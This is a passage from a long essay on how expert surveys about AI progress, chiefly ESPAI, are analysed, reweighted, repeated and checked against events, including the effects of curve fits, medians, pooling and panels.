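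He blames the loss function. A curve that should pass through 90% can overshoot by at most ten percentage points, so the largest penalty for overshooting is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, the same as for passing through 60% instead of 50%. But moving from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion. For the respondent whose 90% became 99.98%, the odds rose from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

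$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3} \Bigl[p_j \ln F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\ln\bigl(1-F(t_j)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

which punishes false certainty much more. Compared with a perfect fit, turning 90% into 99.98% costs about 26 times as much as turning 50% into 60%. With this loss, the gamma no longer ignores a point, though it still can't hit all three.

Adamczewski matched all three using what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass exactly through any set of points. He developed them, and their mathematics is proprietary. He has published the fitted curves, so anyone can repeat the later steps, but fitting new ones requires a paid service. This would be a serious drawback if the choice of curve greatly affected the final result.

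### Why bad fits hardly change the average

The choice of fitting method doesn't seem to affect the averaged curve much. Adamczewski switched from squared error to log loss, then from the gamma to his flexible curves, and also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull, all with little effect. He suspects that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

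This may be partly because the analysts average the probabilities respondents give for each date, not the dates at which respondents reach a given probability. A respondent might give the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the fixed-years format, which are 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Curves from three common families can pass through the last two points and come within one percentage point of the first.

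| Curve | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2073 | Year with a 50% chance | Chance by 2116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 2165 | 28% |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2181 | 26% |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 2252 | 22% |

The three curves reach 50% up to 87 years apart, so they are not a reliable guide to when this person thinks FAOL has an even chance. But in 2116 the curves are within six percentage points of each other, and the average for that year uses only their heights in that year. Many other respondents gave answers that constrain the curve more tightly, so the choice of curve affects the average even less.

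The example also shows that the FAOL date is weaker than the HLMI date because it relies on extrapolating the curves for half of the respondents. The fixed-years format asked them about years up to 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for FAOL. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within that range, but the FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years past it.

The averaged FAOL curve is also very flat, so a small change in its height shifts the date a lot. This may explain a discrepancy in the published figures. Adamczewski's table of the earlier results gives 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, but his own text and Grace and colleagues both give 2116. For HLMI, the table matches the paper's 2047. Both FAOL figures are supposed to come from gamma curves fitted using squared errors and combined with a mean, and he doesn't explain the difference.

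He wrote new code from scratch, and slightly different fits could explain the six-year gap. The averaged FAOL curve takes about 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or half a percentage point a year on average, and it flattens as it rises. Six years around the 50% point therefore corresponds to a difference of less than three percentage points. Portfolio also gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022 where the original analysis had 2060, as one would expect if somebody had refitted the old answers. A copying slip is possible too, because 2110 also appears in the row above as the year in which HLMI reaches 80%. Until somebody traces the cause, 2116 is the better figure to quote because it is the one in the paper, but its last digit deserves little weight.

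### From the mean to the median

Replacing the mean of the curves with their median had a much larger effect than changing the curves. Suppose five respondents give FAOL a 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90% chance by 2060. The mean is about 22%, mostly because of the 90% answer, and the median is 5%. For 2200, the same respondents answer 5%, 90%, 97%, 99% and 100%. The mean is then about 78%, mostly because of the 5% answer, and the median is 97%.

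The median curve starts below the mean curve, later crosses it and then stays above it, so it rises more steeply and makes the group look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations.

For FAOL, the reason is an unusually deep split among respondents. In 2040 and 2060, most of their curves are very low and a minority are high. By 2080 and 2100, respondents form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with few in between. By 2500, most are almost certain that FAOL will have happened, but a sizeable minority still disagree. The HLMI curves are also lopsided, but they never split into two clusters like this.

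When opinion is split almost evenly between two extremes, the median can be misleading. If 51 people in a hundred say 3% and 49 say 97%, the median is 3%. If two people then switch from 3% to 97%, the median jumps to 97%, while the mean only moves from 49% to 51%. But a mean of about 50% is nobody's opinion, so a chart of the individual answers is more useful than any average.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience and because the alternatives fail. A few enormous answers make the mean of the years useless. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work with the many curves at 0% or 100%, and is undefined if both values occur in the same year.

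Some of this comes from computer arithmetic. Computers can store a tiny number such as $10^{-18}$, but they round $1 - 10^{-18}$ to exactly 1. An extreme optimist therefore counts as completely certain while an equally extreme pessimist doesn't, which biases the result towards optimism. Better software could fix that, but many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves, and there is no way to determine from those numbers alone whether they meant them literally.

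### One date for two questions

Adamczewski's other large change was to pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL and take the median of all the curves. Because 1,714 people had answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL, he drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight. Each FAOL respondent therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as an HLMI respondent.

The table compares his result with the two original curves. He changed both the pooling and the average, so the third row gives a rough estimate of what pooling alone would have done. The estimate uses the point halfway between the two original curves in each year and assumes that both rise more and more slowly.

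| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 (2116 in the paper) | 2843 |
| Both pooled, mean (rough estimate) | About 2037 | Between 2060 and 2080 | 2140 or later |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073, since it would have put the 50% year between 2060 and 2080 even with the mean. Using the median instead of the mean mainly changed the two ends, making the 20% year about a decade later and the 80% year at least 37 years earlier. As a result, the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the original HLMI forecast did, even though half of its weight comes from people who gave much later dates for FAOL.

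Adamczewski recommends reporting the 20% and 80% years instead of the 50% year. His range runs from 2048 to 2103, or 55 years, whereas using the mean would have given a range of at least a century. The difference is almost entirely due to his decision not to use the mean, which is the choice he is least sure about. The flexible curves, in which he is highly confident, have almost no effect on the range.

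He defends pooling on the practical grounds that most readers will remember one number whatever the analysts publish, and if there are two, they will choose the one that suits them. To see which they choose, he looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

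The sample is small, at seven articles, and it comes from the first two pages of search results, so it isn't random. But if writers who gave a single date had been equally likely to choose either one, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would have been 1 in 64. News reports may also favor HLMI in less obvious ways. Portfolio gives both dates for the 2024 wave, but it follows only HLMI through all four waves, under a heading about high-level machine intelligence getting closer.

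Grace and colleagues combine the two answer formats, even though the choice of format changes the estimated time to HLMI by a factor of two. Adamczewski also argues that they therefore can't object in principle to averaging over the difference between tasks and occupations.

The formats ask about the same event by design, so any gap between them must come from how people answer. But HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and the two questions differ in other ways too. If respondents have two events in mind, a 50% year of 2073 is not a forecast of either one. A ministry that wants to know when machines will be able to do any single task could plan for a date 26 years too late.

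Giving the two questions equal weight was also a choice. If every answer had counted equally, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the pooled date would have been earlier. Equal weights make sense for two wordings of one question, but if one of the wordings is confusing, it shouldn't get half the weight.

Whether pooling is right therefore depends on why the two forecasts differ, which nobody knows yet. Until an experiment settles it, the safest headline gives both dates in one sentence, so that a writer has to delete half of it to mislead anyone. A pooled date can follow, as long as it comes with its weights. (Adamczewski shows the separate curves in his report too, and rates his own confidence in pooling as moderate.)

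### Leaving out answers and reweighting the rest

Analysts decide whose answers count before they fit any curves. According to Portfolio, they removed 472 people from the 2024 wave whom they had invited by mistake. Including them would have moved every average by 23% of the difference between their average and everyone else's. For example, if their mean probability of extinction had been five percentage points lower, the published 18.3% would have become about 17.1%.

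Removing respondents who were invited by mistake is fairly safe, because the reason is unrelated to their answers. Removing people because their answers look careless or impossible is riskier, especially if the analysts have already seen how this would change the result. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires in their 2025 survey of AI researchers. That is enough to change an average noticeably if the excluded people held different views.

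A 2026 survey on AI's economic effects measured how much such decisions mattered. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes in 2030 and 2050. Everyone gave one overall forecast for each outcome, plus separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

These answers can contradict each other. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 3% with moderate progress and 6% with rapid progress can't consistently expect 7% overall. If $q_s$ is the median forecast in scenario $s$ and the scenarios cover every possibility, the overall median $q$ has to satisfy

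$$\min_s q_s \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; \max_s q_s.$$

The organisers checked for this and for six other oddities, such as a growth rate above 30% a year, or a forecast that AI would push an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of participants expected. They emailed the experts whose answers failed a check and told them they could revise their answers but didn't have to. Afterwards they discarded only answers that broke the rule above, and only for the outcome and year concerned.

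Keeping answers despite the other oddities was wise. A person who disagrees with 85% of the panel may have mistyped but may also be right. If analysts delete such answers, the panel will seem to agree more than it does. Even a polite email could persuade some people to give up an unusual view they had good reasons for.

The checks changed the results very little. Economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 with rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. Also with rapid progress, AI experts' forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 fell from 55% to 54%.

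The general public's answers are a cleaner test of the exclusions, because the organisers didn't invite the public to revise anything. The exclusions cut the number of people in the growth results from 401 to 261, a loss of 35%, compared with 7% among economists. Even so, the public's median forecast for growth in 2050 with rapid progress only fell from 5% to 4.5%, so the people who contradicted themselves apparently held much the same views as everyone else.

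The organisers also reweighted the economists' answers, because those who took part differed from those invited. Only 26% of participants had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the people on the invitation list. North Americans made up 35% of participants and 55% of the list. The organisers used a method called raking, which first adjusts participants' weights until the shares for experience match the list, then does the same for region. The second adjustment changes the experience shares, so the software repeats both steps until experience and region both match.

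| Economists' median forecast | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in 2050, rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, overall | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid AI progress | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Reweighting made the growth forecasts more cautious and the labour forecasts more dramatic, so analysts couldn't have guessed the direction beforehand. The changes are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty, but larger than the effect of reweighting ESPAI by region of study, which would move the HLMI date by less than a year. They are larger because the economists who took part were much less typical of those invited than ESPAI's respondents were.

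Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise, because a few people end up counting for a lot. The heaviest weight among the economists was about 13 times the lightest. If person $i$ has weight $w_i$, the sample is roughly as informative as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Correcting for experience alone would give each veteran a weight of 2.2 and everyone else 0.58, and the 69 economists would then provide about as much precision as 46 equally weighted ones. That loss is acceptable if veterans think differently from their younger colleagues, but otherwise the weighting reduces the effective sample by a third without correcting any bias.

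Raking also can't correct for anything that the analysts didn't record, such as an unusual interest in AI.

### Giving one dataset to many teams

Adamczewski is one person reanalysing one survey, and another analyst might have made different changes. In a few studies in other fields, researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question to see how far their results differ.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means that darker-skinned players had almost three times the odds of getting a red card. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players. Neither the teams' expertise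 nor their expectations explained the differences between their estimates well.

Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded each team's decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, but these explained very little of the variation in the results.

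These studies show that a confidence interval from one analysis leaves out the variation in results between analysts. The same is true of the interval around ESPAI's averaged curve. If the analysts had used the median instead, they would have published quite different dates with an equally narrow interval.

The comparison is imperfect because the football and immigration teams had to estimate a causal effect from data in which many things vary together, so they had to decide which other influences to adjust for. ESPAI's analysts only have to summarise what people said, which leaves fewer decisions. The variation in ESPAI's results is also easier to explain than the variation among the immigration teams' results. Adamczewski changed one thing at a time and found that the curves hardly mattered, whereas pooling and the median mattered a great deal.

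ESPAI's analysts mostly have to decide what the published number should stand for, and technical skill can't settle that. Two competent teams could fit identical curves and still disagree about whether a single date should represent both questions, or whether half of the respondents can outvote the rest. A many-team study of ESPAI could still be worthwhile, because the teams might think of reasonable options that neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski considered. It would also be cheap, since the answers are already public.

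### A way to report the result

These findings suggest that analysts producing forecasts like ESPAI's should publish a plan before anyone answers the survey. The plan would cover which answers they will exclude, which curves they will fit, how they will average those curves and which figure will be the headline. If they later find a good reason to depart from it, they can do so openly and report both results. Having a plan stops them from choosing the version with the most striking date, even unintentionally, though the planned choices may still be wrong.

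After the survey, analysts can run every reasonable combination of choices. For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), they could use the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labor (FAOL) or both pooled, from the fixed-years format, the fixed-probabilities format or both combined. They could also fit gamma or flexible curves, take the mean or the median, and include or exclude doubtful answers. That makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 72$ analyses. A chart of all 72 results would show readers which choices change the forecast year.

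Such a grid can mislead, because the analysts decide what goes into it. If they added ten more families of curves, they would get hundreds of nearly identical results, and the forecast would look very robust even though they had tested nothing important. The share of analyses that give a date before 2060 is therefore not a probability. It is more useful to change one choice at a time and report how far the result moves.

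The published summary should give at least two points on the curve. Adamczewski suggests the years with a 20% and an 80% chance, since a 50% year alone looks like a prediction that the event will happen then. These years are 2031 and 2110 for the original HLMI curve, and 2051 and 2843 for FAOL. Readers should take the year 2843 as a sign that the upper part of the FAOL curve means very little. It would be more honest to say that the average doesn't reach 80% for centuries.

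Readers also need to see how much the respondents disagree. Earlier charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen curves, whereas Adamczewski shades the area containing the middle half of respondents' curves. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart. Some of this spread comes from pooling two questions and two formats, so analysts should also publish these ranges separately for each question and format.

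Finally, the analysts should release the anonymised answers and the code. Grace and colleagues put the 2023 data and questions online, which made the reanalysis possible. The original code was harder to reuse because it was split across notebooks that had to be run in a particular, undocumented order. Adamczewski's replacement is public and includes automatic tests, and the ESPAI team planned to use it for later waves. Anyone can change a setting and produce a new curve, or rerun the old settings to check whether FAOL comes out at 2110 or 2116.

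## Repeating the survey

Adamczewski and the original analysts got different years from the same answers. Only repeating the survey can show whether the same researchers would give those answers again, or whether a different group would. What a repeat can show depends on who answers it and how much time has passed.

### What different repeats measure

Mara gave 2045 as her 50% year. If an analyst had asked her again two weeks later, without showing her the first answer, she might have said 2052. Little about AI changes in two weeks, so most of that difference would be noise, such as rounding or a different example coming to mind. To measure the noise, the analyst would ask many people twice and correlate their first and second answers. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of people's settled beliefs and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the noise, the expected correlation is

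$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that everyone repeats their answer, and 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second. Kauk's figure of 0.54 for single answers from language models is a statistic of this kind. AI Impacts doesn't list such a test among the checks in its FAQ. The interval between the two questions also matters, because after a day people remember what they typed and look more consistent than they are, and after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

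A stable average doesn't prove that individual respondents have settled beliefs, because noise in their answers cancels out across a large group. Suppose 1,700 people answer the same question twice, with a standard deviation of 25 years each time and half of the variance due to noise. One person's two answers would typically differ by about 25 years, while the group's two averages would differ by only about 0.6 years.

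Surveying a new sample at the same time tests whether the group's answer depends on who happened to reply. ESPAI's closest equivalent compares respondents from the two original venues with those from the four added in 2023, and the two groups gave nearly the same HLMI forecast.

A later wave with a fresh sample mixes everything together. The change in its result is roughly

$$\text{change} = \text{opinion} + \text{sample} + \text{wording} + \text{analysis} + \text{chance},$$

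and only the first term is about researchers changing their minds.

### The four waves

The table gives the main results of each wave. The extinction column gives answers to the general question about future AI advances, which sets no time limit.

| Answers collected | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Extinction, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | Over 15% | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked |
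| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last row comes from Portfolio's report. AI Impacts published those results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so even the newest wave describes what researchers thought before 2025.

Some of these years differ slightly between publications, though the differences matter little for forecasts that move by decades. Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 forecast for HLMI both as 2060 and as 37 years away, which would be 2059, the year Portfolio gives. The two figures may differ only in rounding, since counting 37 and a half years from the middle of the survey would give 2060. Rounding may also explain why some accounts give 2138 instead of 2136 for the 2016 forecast for FAOL, since 2136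 is exactly 120 years after the survey and 120 looks like a rounded number.

Calendar years can hide changes of opinion. The forecast for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it went from 45 years away to 37 or 38. If researchers had kept saying "in 45 years", the 2022 forecast would have been 2067. Instead, the time remaining shrank roughly as fast as time passed, as it would if researchers had a fixed date in mind. The forecast for FAOL moved further away, from 120 years to 142.

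### Explaining the shift between 2022 and 2023

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL forecast 48 years earlier. Chance can be ruled out as the main cause. Grace and colleagues compared the two waves with Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the highest and lowest answers, so that a few extreme answers can't determine the result. They used only the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents state years directly. If nothing had changed between the waves, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI ($p = 0.0001$) and once in 190 for FAOL ($p = 0.0052$).

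These tests show that the two groups answered differently, but not why. The added venues don't explain the shift for HLMI, and they could account for at most six of the 48 years for FAOL. The wording was nearly identical in both waves. Both also split respondents between the two answer formats, and the shift is too large to come from a change in that mix. Even the longer of the two format-specific HLMI forecasts in the 2023 wave, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in the 2022 wave.

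The pool of respondents changed in a way that the venue comparison can't detect. Each wave invites people who published in the previous year, so the 2023 list included newcomers who had entered the field too recently to be on the 2022 list, and left out people who had stopped publishing. If newcomers expect faster progress, the forecast will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. Analysts could check this by comparing people who had been in the field equally long in both waves. One year's turnover seems unlikely to explain a 13-year shift, however, because the newcomers would have to differ enormously from everyone else.

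Most of the HLMI shift is therefore probably a real change of opinion. Between the surveys came the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters about AI risk and the first serious government debates on regulation. The survey can't separate their effects. Researchers may have learned something from ChatGPT about how fast the technology was improving, or the public excitement may have made early dates seem more respectable.

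The forecast for FAOL shifted by 48 years and the forecast for HLMI by 13, a difference due mostly to how flat the FAOL curve is. The change in probability for a fixed year is a fairer measure of how much opinion changed. In the 2022 survey, the chance of HLMI by 2060 was 50%. Adamczewski's figures for the 2023 curve put it between 56% and 74%, assuming the curve rises more and more slowly. The same reasoning for FAOL gives a rise from 50% to between 52% and 72% by 2164, so the two changes of opinion could easily have been the same size.

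### Why the narrower milestones moved less

Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the narrower milestones in the same words in 2022 and 2023. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was 1.0 year earlier. They report a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. With 32 milestones, that standard deviation would normally give a standard error of about 0.35, and they don't explain the difference. The average shift is larger than chance would usually produce with either standard error, but news about AI affects forecasts for many milestones at once, so the 32 shifts aren't independent evidence.

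The one-year shift for the milestones and the 13-year shift for HLMI reflect similar proportional changes in how far away researchers expected these events to be. Most of the milestones were much closer than HLMI to begin with, and fourteen months had passed between the surveys. A milestone that respondents in mid-2022 expected in eight years, and that then moved one year earlier, was less than six years away by October 2023, a reduction of a little under 30%. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, a reduction of 35%.

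Of the 18 milestones in the first survey, in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer waves and only three had earlier ones. Truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons also got later dates, while AI researchers got an earlier one. The general shift to later dates is surprising because in 2022, 56% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 18% said it had been slower.

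Part of the answer is how ESPAI asks the question. The survey kept all of the 2016 milestones, whether or not AI had already reached them, and respondents can't give a date in the past. Suppose that in 2016 people expected a milestone by 2021, and AI reached it in 2020. The earliest answer someone can give in 2023 is "zero years", which counts as 2023. The forecast therefore moves at least two years later, even though AI reached the milestone early.

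The estimated date can move even further in the fixed-years format. A respondent who knows that the milestone has already been reached will enter 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and so will someone who is sure that it will happen nine years from now. Many curves fit those answers, and the software may choose one that puts the milestone several years in the future.

Predicted dates for milestones that AI has reached, or nearly reached, will therefore move later with each wave. This may also have reduced the average shift between 2022 and 2023. It can't explain the later date for surgeons, whose automation is too far away for the lower limit to matter. To remove the problem, the survey could first ask "Has AI already done this?" and then ask only people who answer no for a date. Answers to the first question would also show how many researchers know what current systems can do.

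### Steady medians and sudden jumps

Several answers changed little across waves. One question presents an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent rated this argument about as likely to be right as wrong. In all three waves, the median probability that global technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years.

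Such agreement can be misleading when people mostly choose round numbers. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in the same three waves, even though researchers became noticeably less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the fall in that share is more than four times its standard error.

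The reverse happened with the general extinction question in 2024, when the median doubled from 5% to 10%. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post on the earlier wave, had noted that the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. That rise is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably wasn't chance, but it is much smaller than the doubled median suggests.

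The mean for the general question rose by about two percentage points, which could just about be due to chance. The rise is about twice its standard error if the 2024 answers were as spread out as those of 2023 and half of the respondents again got the general version. The response rate also fell by a third, so part of the increase may come from a change in who answered. A report that compares waves should give the mean and the share of answers above some threshold alongside the median.

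The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, then changed little, reaching 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. (*2022 AI expert survey results* gives 69% for 2022, a difference of two or three people out of 263.) A single survey couldn't have shown whether the 2022 result was a fluke of its sample, but a fluke probably would not have recurred in both later surveys.

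### A repeatable bias is still a bias

The effects of wording and format also keep coming back. The fixed-years format gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and FAOL was more than 50 years behind HLMI in all four waves. This rules out accident, but it doesn't make either answer more accurate. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high are perfectly reliable. Weighing yourself a hundred times will give you a very precise wrong weight, because repetition reduces only the second part of

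$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A constant bias does less harm when analysts compare waves. Scales that always read two kilograms too high will still show a loss of five kilograms correctly. But the biases in ESPAI seem more to multiply the answers than to add a fixed amount to them. In 2023, the fixed-years format roughly doubled the estimated time to HLMI. If it always does so, and the estimate under the other format falls from 40 years to 25, that format will show a fall of 15 years and the fixed-years format a fall of 30. Both will show a reduction of 37.5%. Percentage changes in the time remaining are therefore safer to compare than changes in the predicted calendar year.

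Even this works only if the bias stays the same, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL has widened in relative terms since 2016. Respondents may now understand at least one of the two questions differently, or they may really expect a longer delay between the two events. A change in the ratio of the two forecasts is hard to interpret as long as nobody knows why they differ.

### Returning to the same people

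Surveying a new sample each time can show that a group's answer has changed, but not how many people changed their minds or who they were. If the average forecast stays at 2060, it may be that nobody changed their forecast, or that half of the field moved theirs 20 years earlier and the other half 20 years later. A panel, in which the same people answer every wave, can distinguish these cases.

Panels also measure change more precisely, because each person's usual optimism or pessimism cancels out. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers, $n$ the number of people in each wave and $\rho$ the correlation between one person's answers in the two waves, then

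$$\text{variance of the measured change} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \;\text{ for fresh samples}, \qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} \;\text{ for a panel}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 850 people is as good as two fresh samples of 1,700 each.

As far as the survey's own literature shows, the only published attempt to follow the same ESPAI respondents over time is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 49 people's answers in 2016 and 2019. Their forecast for HLMI moved from 46 years away to 57, which put it in 2076; repeating "46 years" in 2019 would have given 2065. This increase does not match well with the forecast from ESPAI's new sample in 2022, which was about the same as in 2016, and it may only have been chance.

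Among the new respondents in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the median probability of an extremely good outcome from human-level AI was 20%, the same as in the first ESPAI wave in 2016. By 2022, ESPAI's median for such an outcome had fallen to 10%. The 2019 median for an extremely bad outcome was lower than the first wave's.

LEAP is a standing panel of experts who answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public who answer for comparison. It can return to the same experts when something happens. In a wave in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked about a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task the best AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey opened on 20 April, when the figure for 80%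 success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, near the end of the survey period, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos.

Panelists who answered in the last days could therefore know something that the others didn't. Comparing the early answers with the late ones would give only a rough idea of how much the news mattered, because people who answer at the last minute may differ in other ways from those who answer at once. With a panel, analysts can correct for some of this by looking at how the two groups answered earlier questions. Asking everyone the same question again a month later would be even better.

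Panels have their own problems, and dropout is the most serious. Suppose 60 members of a panel expect some event in 2040 and 40 expect it in 2060, which makes the average 2048. If 20 of those who said 2060 leave, the average becomes 2045 although nobody has changed their mind. Analysts can catch this error by comparing only the people who answered both times, but they can't know what the 20 would have said later. A monthly panel that loses 3% of its remaining members each time loses 31% in a year.

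Panelists also learn from taking part. People who answer questions about AI every month may follow the news more closely, get used to thinking in probabilities and find out what the other experts think. This may well make them better forecasters, but it makes them less typical of the experts they are supposed to represent. To measure the effect, organisers can recruit a few new members at random from the original list each time and compare their answers with those of existing members.

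Combining a panel with fresh samples would suit ESPAI. Many researchers publish regularly at the same conferences, so some of the people who answered in 2022 probably answered again in 2023 or 2024. If AI Impacts could match their answers without revealing who they are, it would have a panel at almost no extra cost. It could also ask a few hundred respondents to answer five of the questions again after three weeks. Comparing their two sets of answers would show how much of the wide variation among researchers reflects real disagreement and how much is noise in individual answers.

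### Checking forecasts against events

Repeated surveys can give consistent answers that are wrong. Accuracy can only be judged against what happens, and ESPAI's most famous forecasts will not be due for decades. The earliest part of the 2023 HLMI curve is a 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that will be only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. The survey gave that outcome a 90% chance, and a much bolder forecaster who put HLMI at 50% by 2027 would have given it a 50% chance, so the evidence would favour the survey by only 1.8 to 1.

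The narrower milestones offer a better test of the forecasts, because respondents in 2023 gave all but six of the 39 at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the milestones should become feasible before the year by which respondents gave them a 50% chance.

ESPAI's milestone forecasts are hard to score because "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. A task is clearly feasible once a system has done it. If no system has, the task may be impossible, or no lab may have thought it worth a year's work to build, for example, a robot that wins a five-kilometre race through a city. Forecasts about milestones that nobody attempts will look like failed predictions. Analysts would need independent judges to decide such cases, preferably people who don't know what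 the survey had forecast.

The milestones also tend to arrive together, which makes any score harder to interpret. If all 39 were independent, between 13 and 26 of them should nearly always come before their 50% year, and 35 early arrivals would show that researchers had been too cautious. But if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as three independent milestones. Then 35 early arrivals could result from one surprise, which the researchers may have thought possible but unlikely.

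Forecasts for a single year can be checked sooner. The website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses their forecasts. The survey is meant partly to track whether the world is moving towards a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, its abilities grow rapidly and serious dangers follow, so its questions have some bearing on the long-range forecasts, unlike random questions about next year's technology. Still, skill at one-year forecasts may not carry over to distant ones.

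LEAP's questions about METR's measurement will also have answers soon, at least in part. Panelists forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the year in which this figure would reach eight hours. The two forecasts can already be checked against each other. The last two columns show how long the figure would take to double, first between the start of the survey and the end of 2026, and then from that point until it reaches eight hours.

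| Group | End of 2026 | Year of eight hours | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 7 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 7 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 8 months | 85 to 93 months |

All three groups expected rapid growth until December and slower growth afterwards, with the experts expecting it to become at least four times slower. They may have had reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, but a sudden slowdown just after the year in the question would be quite a coincidence. More probably, many of them answered the first question by extending the recent trend and the second by judging when AI could do a full day's work. If so, they would change at least one of the two forecasts after comparing them.

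The measurement may not last long enough to settle the second question. METR estimated that the early version of Mythos completes tasks of at least 16 hours half of the time, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. The task length at 80% success is lower, so it can still grow for a while before reaching that limit. But a forecast for 2030 is only useful if somebody keeps writing harder tasks until then and the new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

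The series of waves allows one more check before any of the long-range events is due. People who use all the information they have shouldn't be able to predict in which direction they will revise their forecasts. If they expected to raise a probability next year, they should raise it now. For an event $A$, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later:

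$$P_{\text{now}}(A) = E\bigl[P_{\text{later}}(A)\bigr].$$

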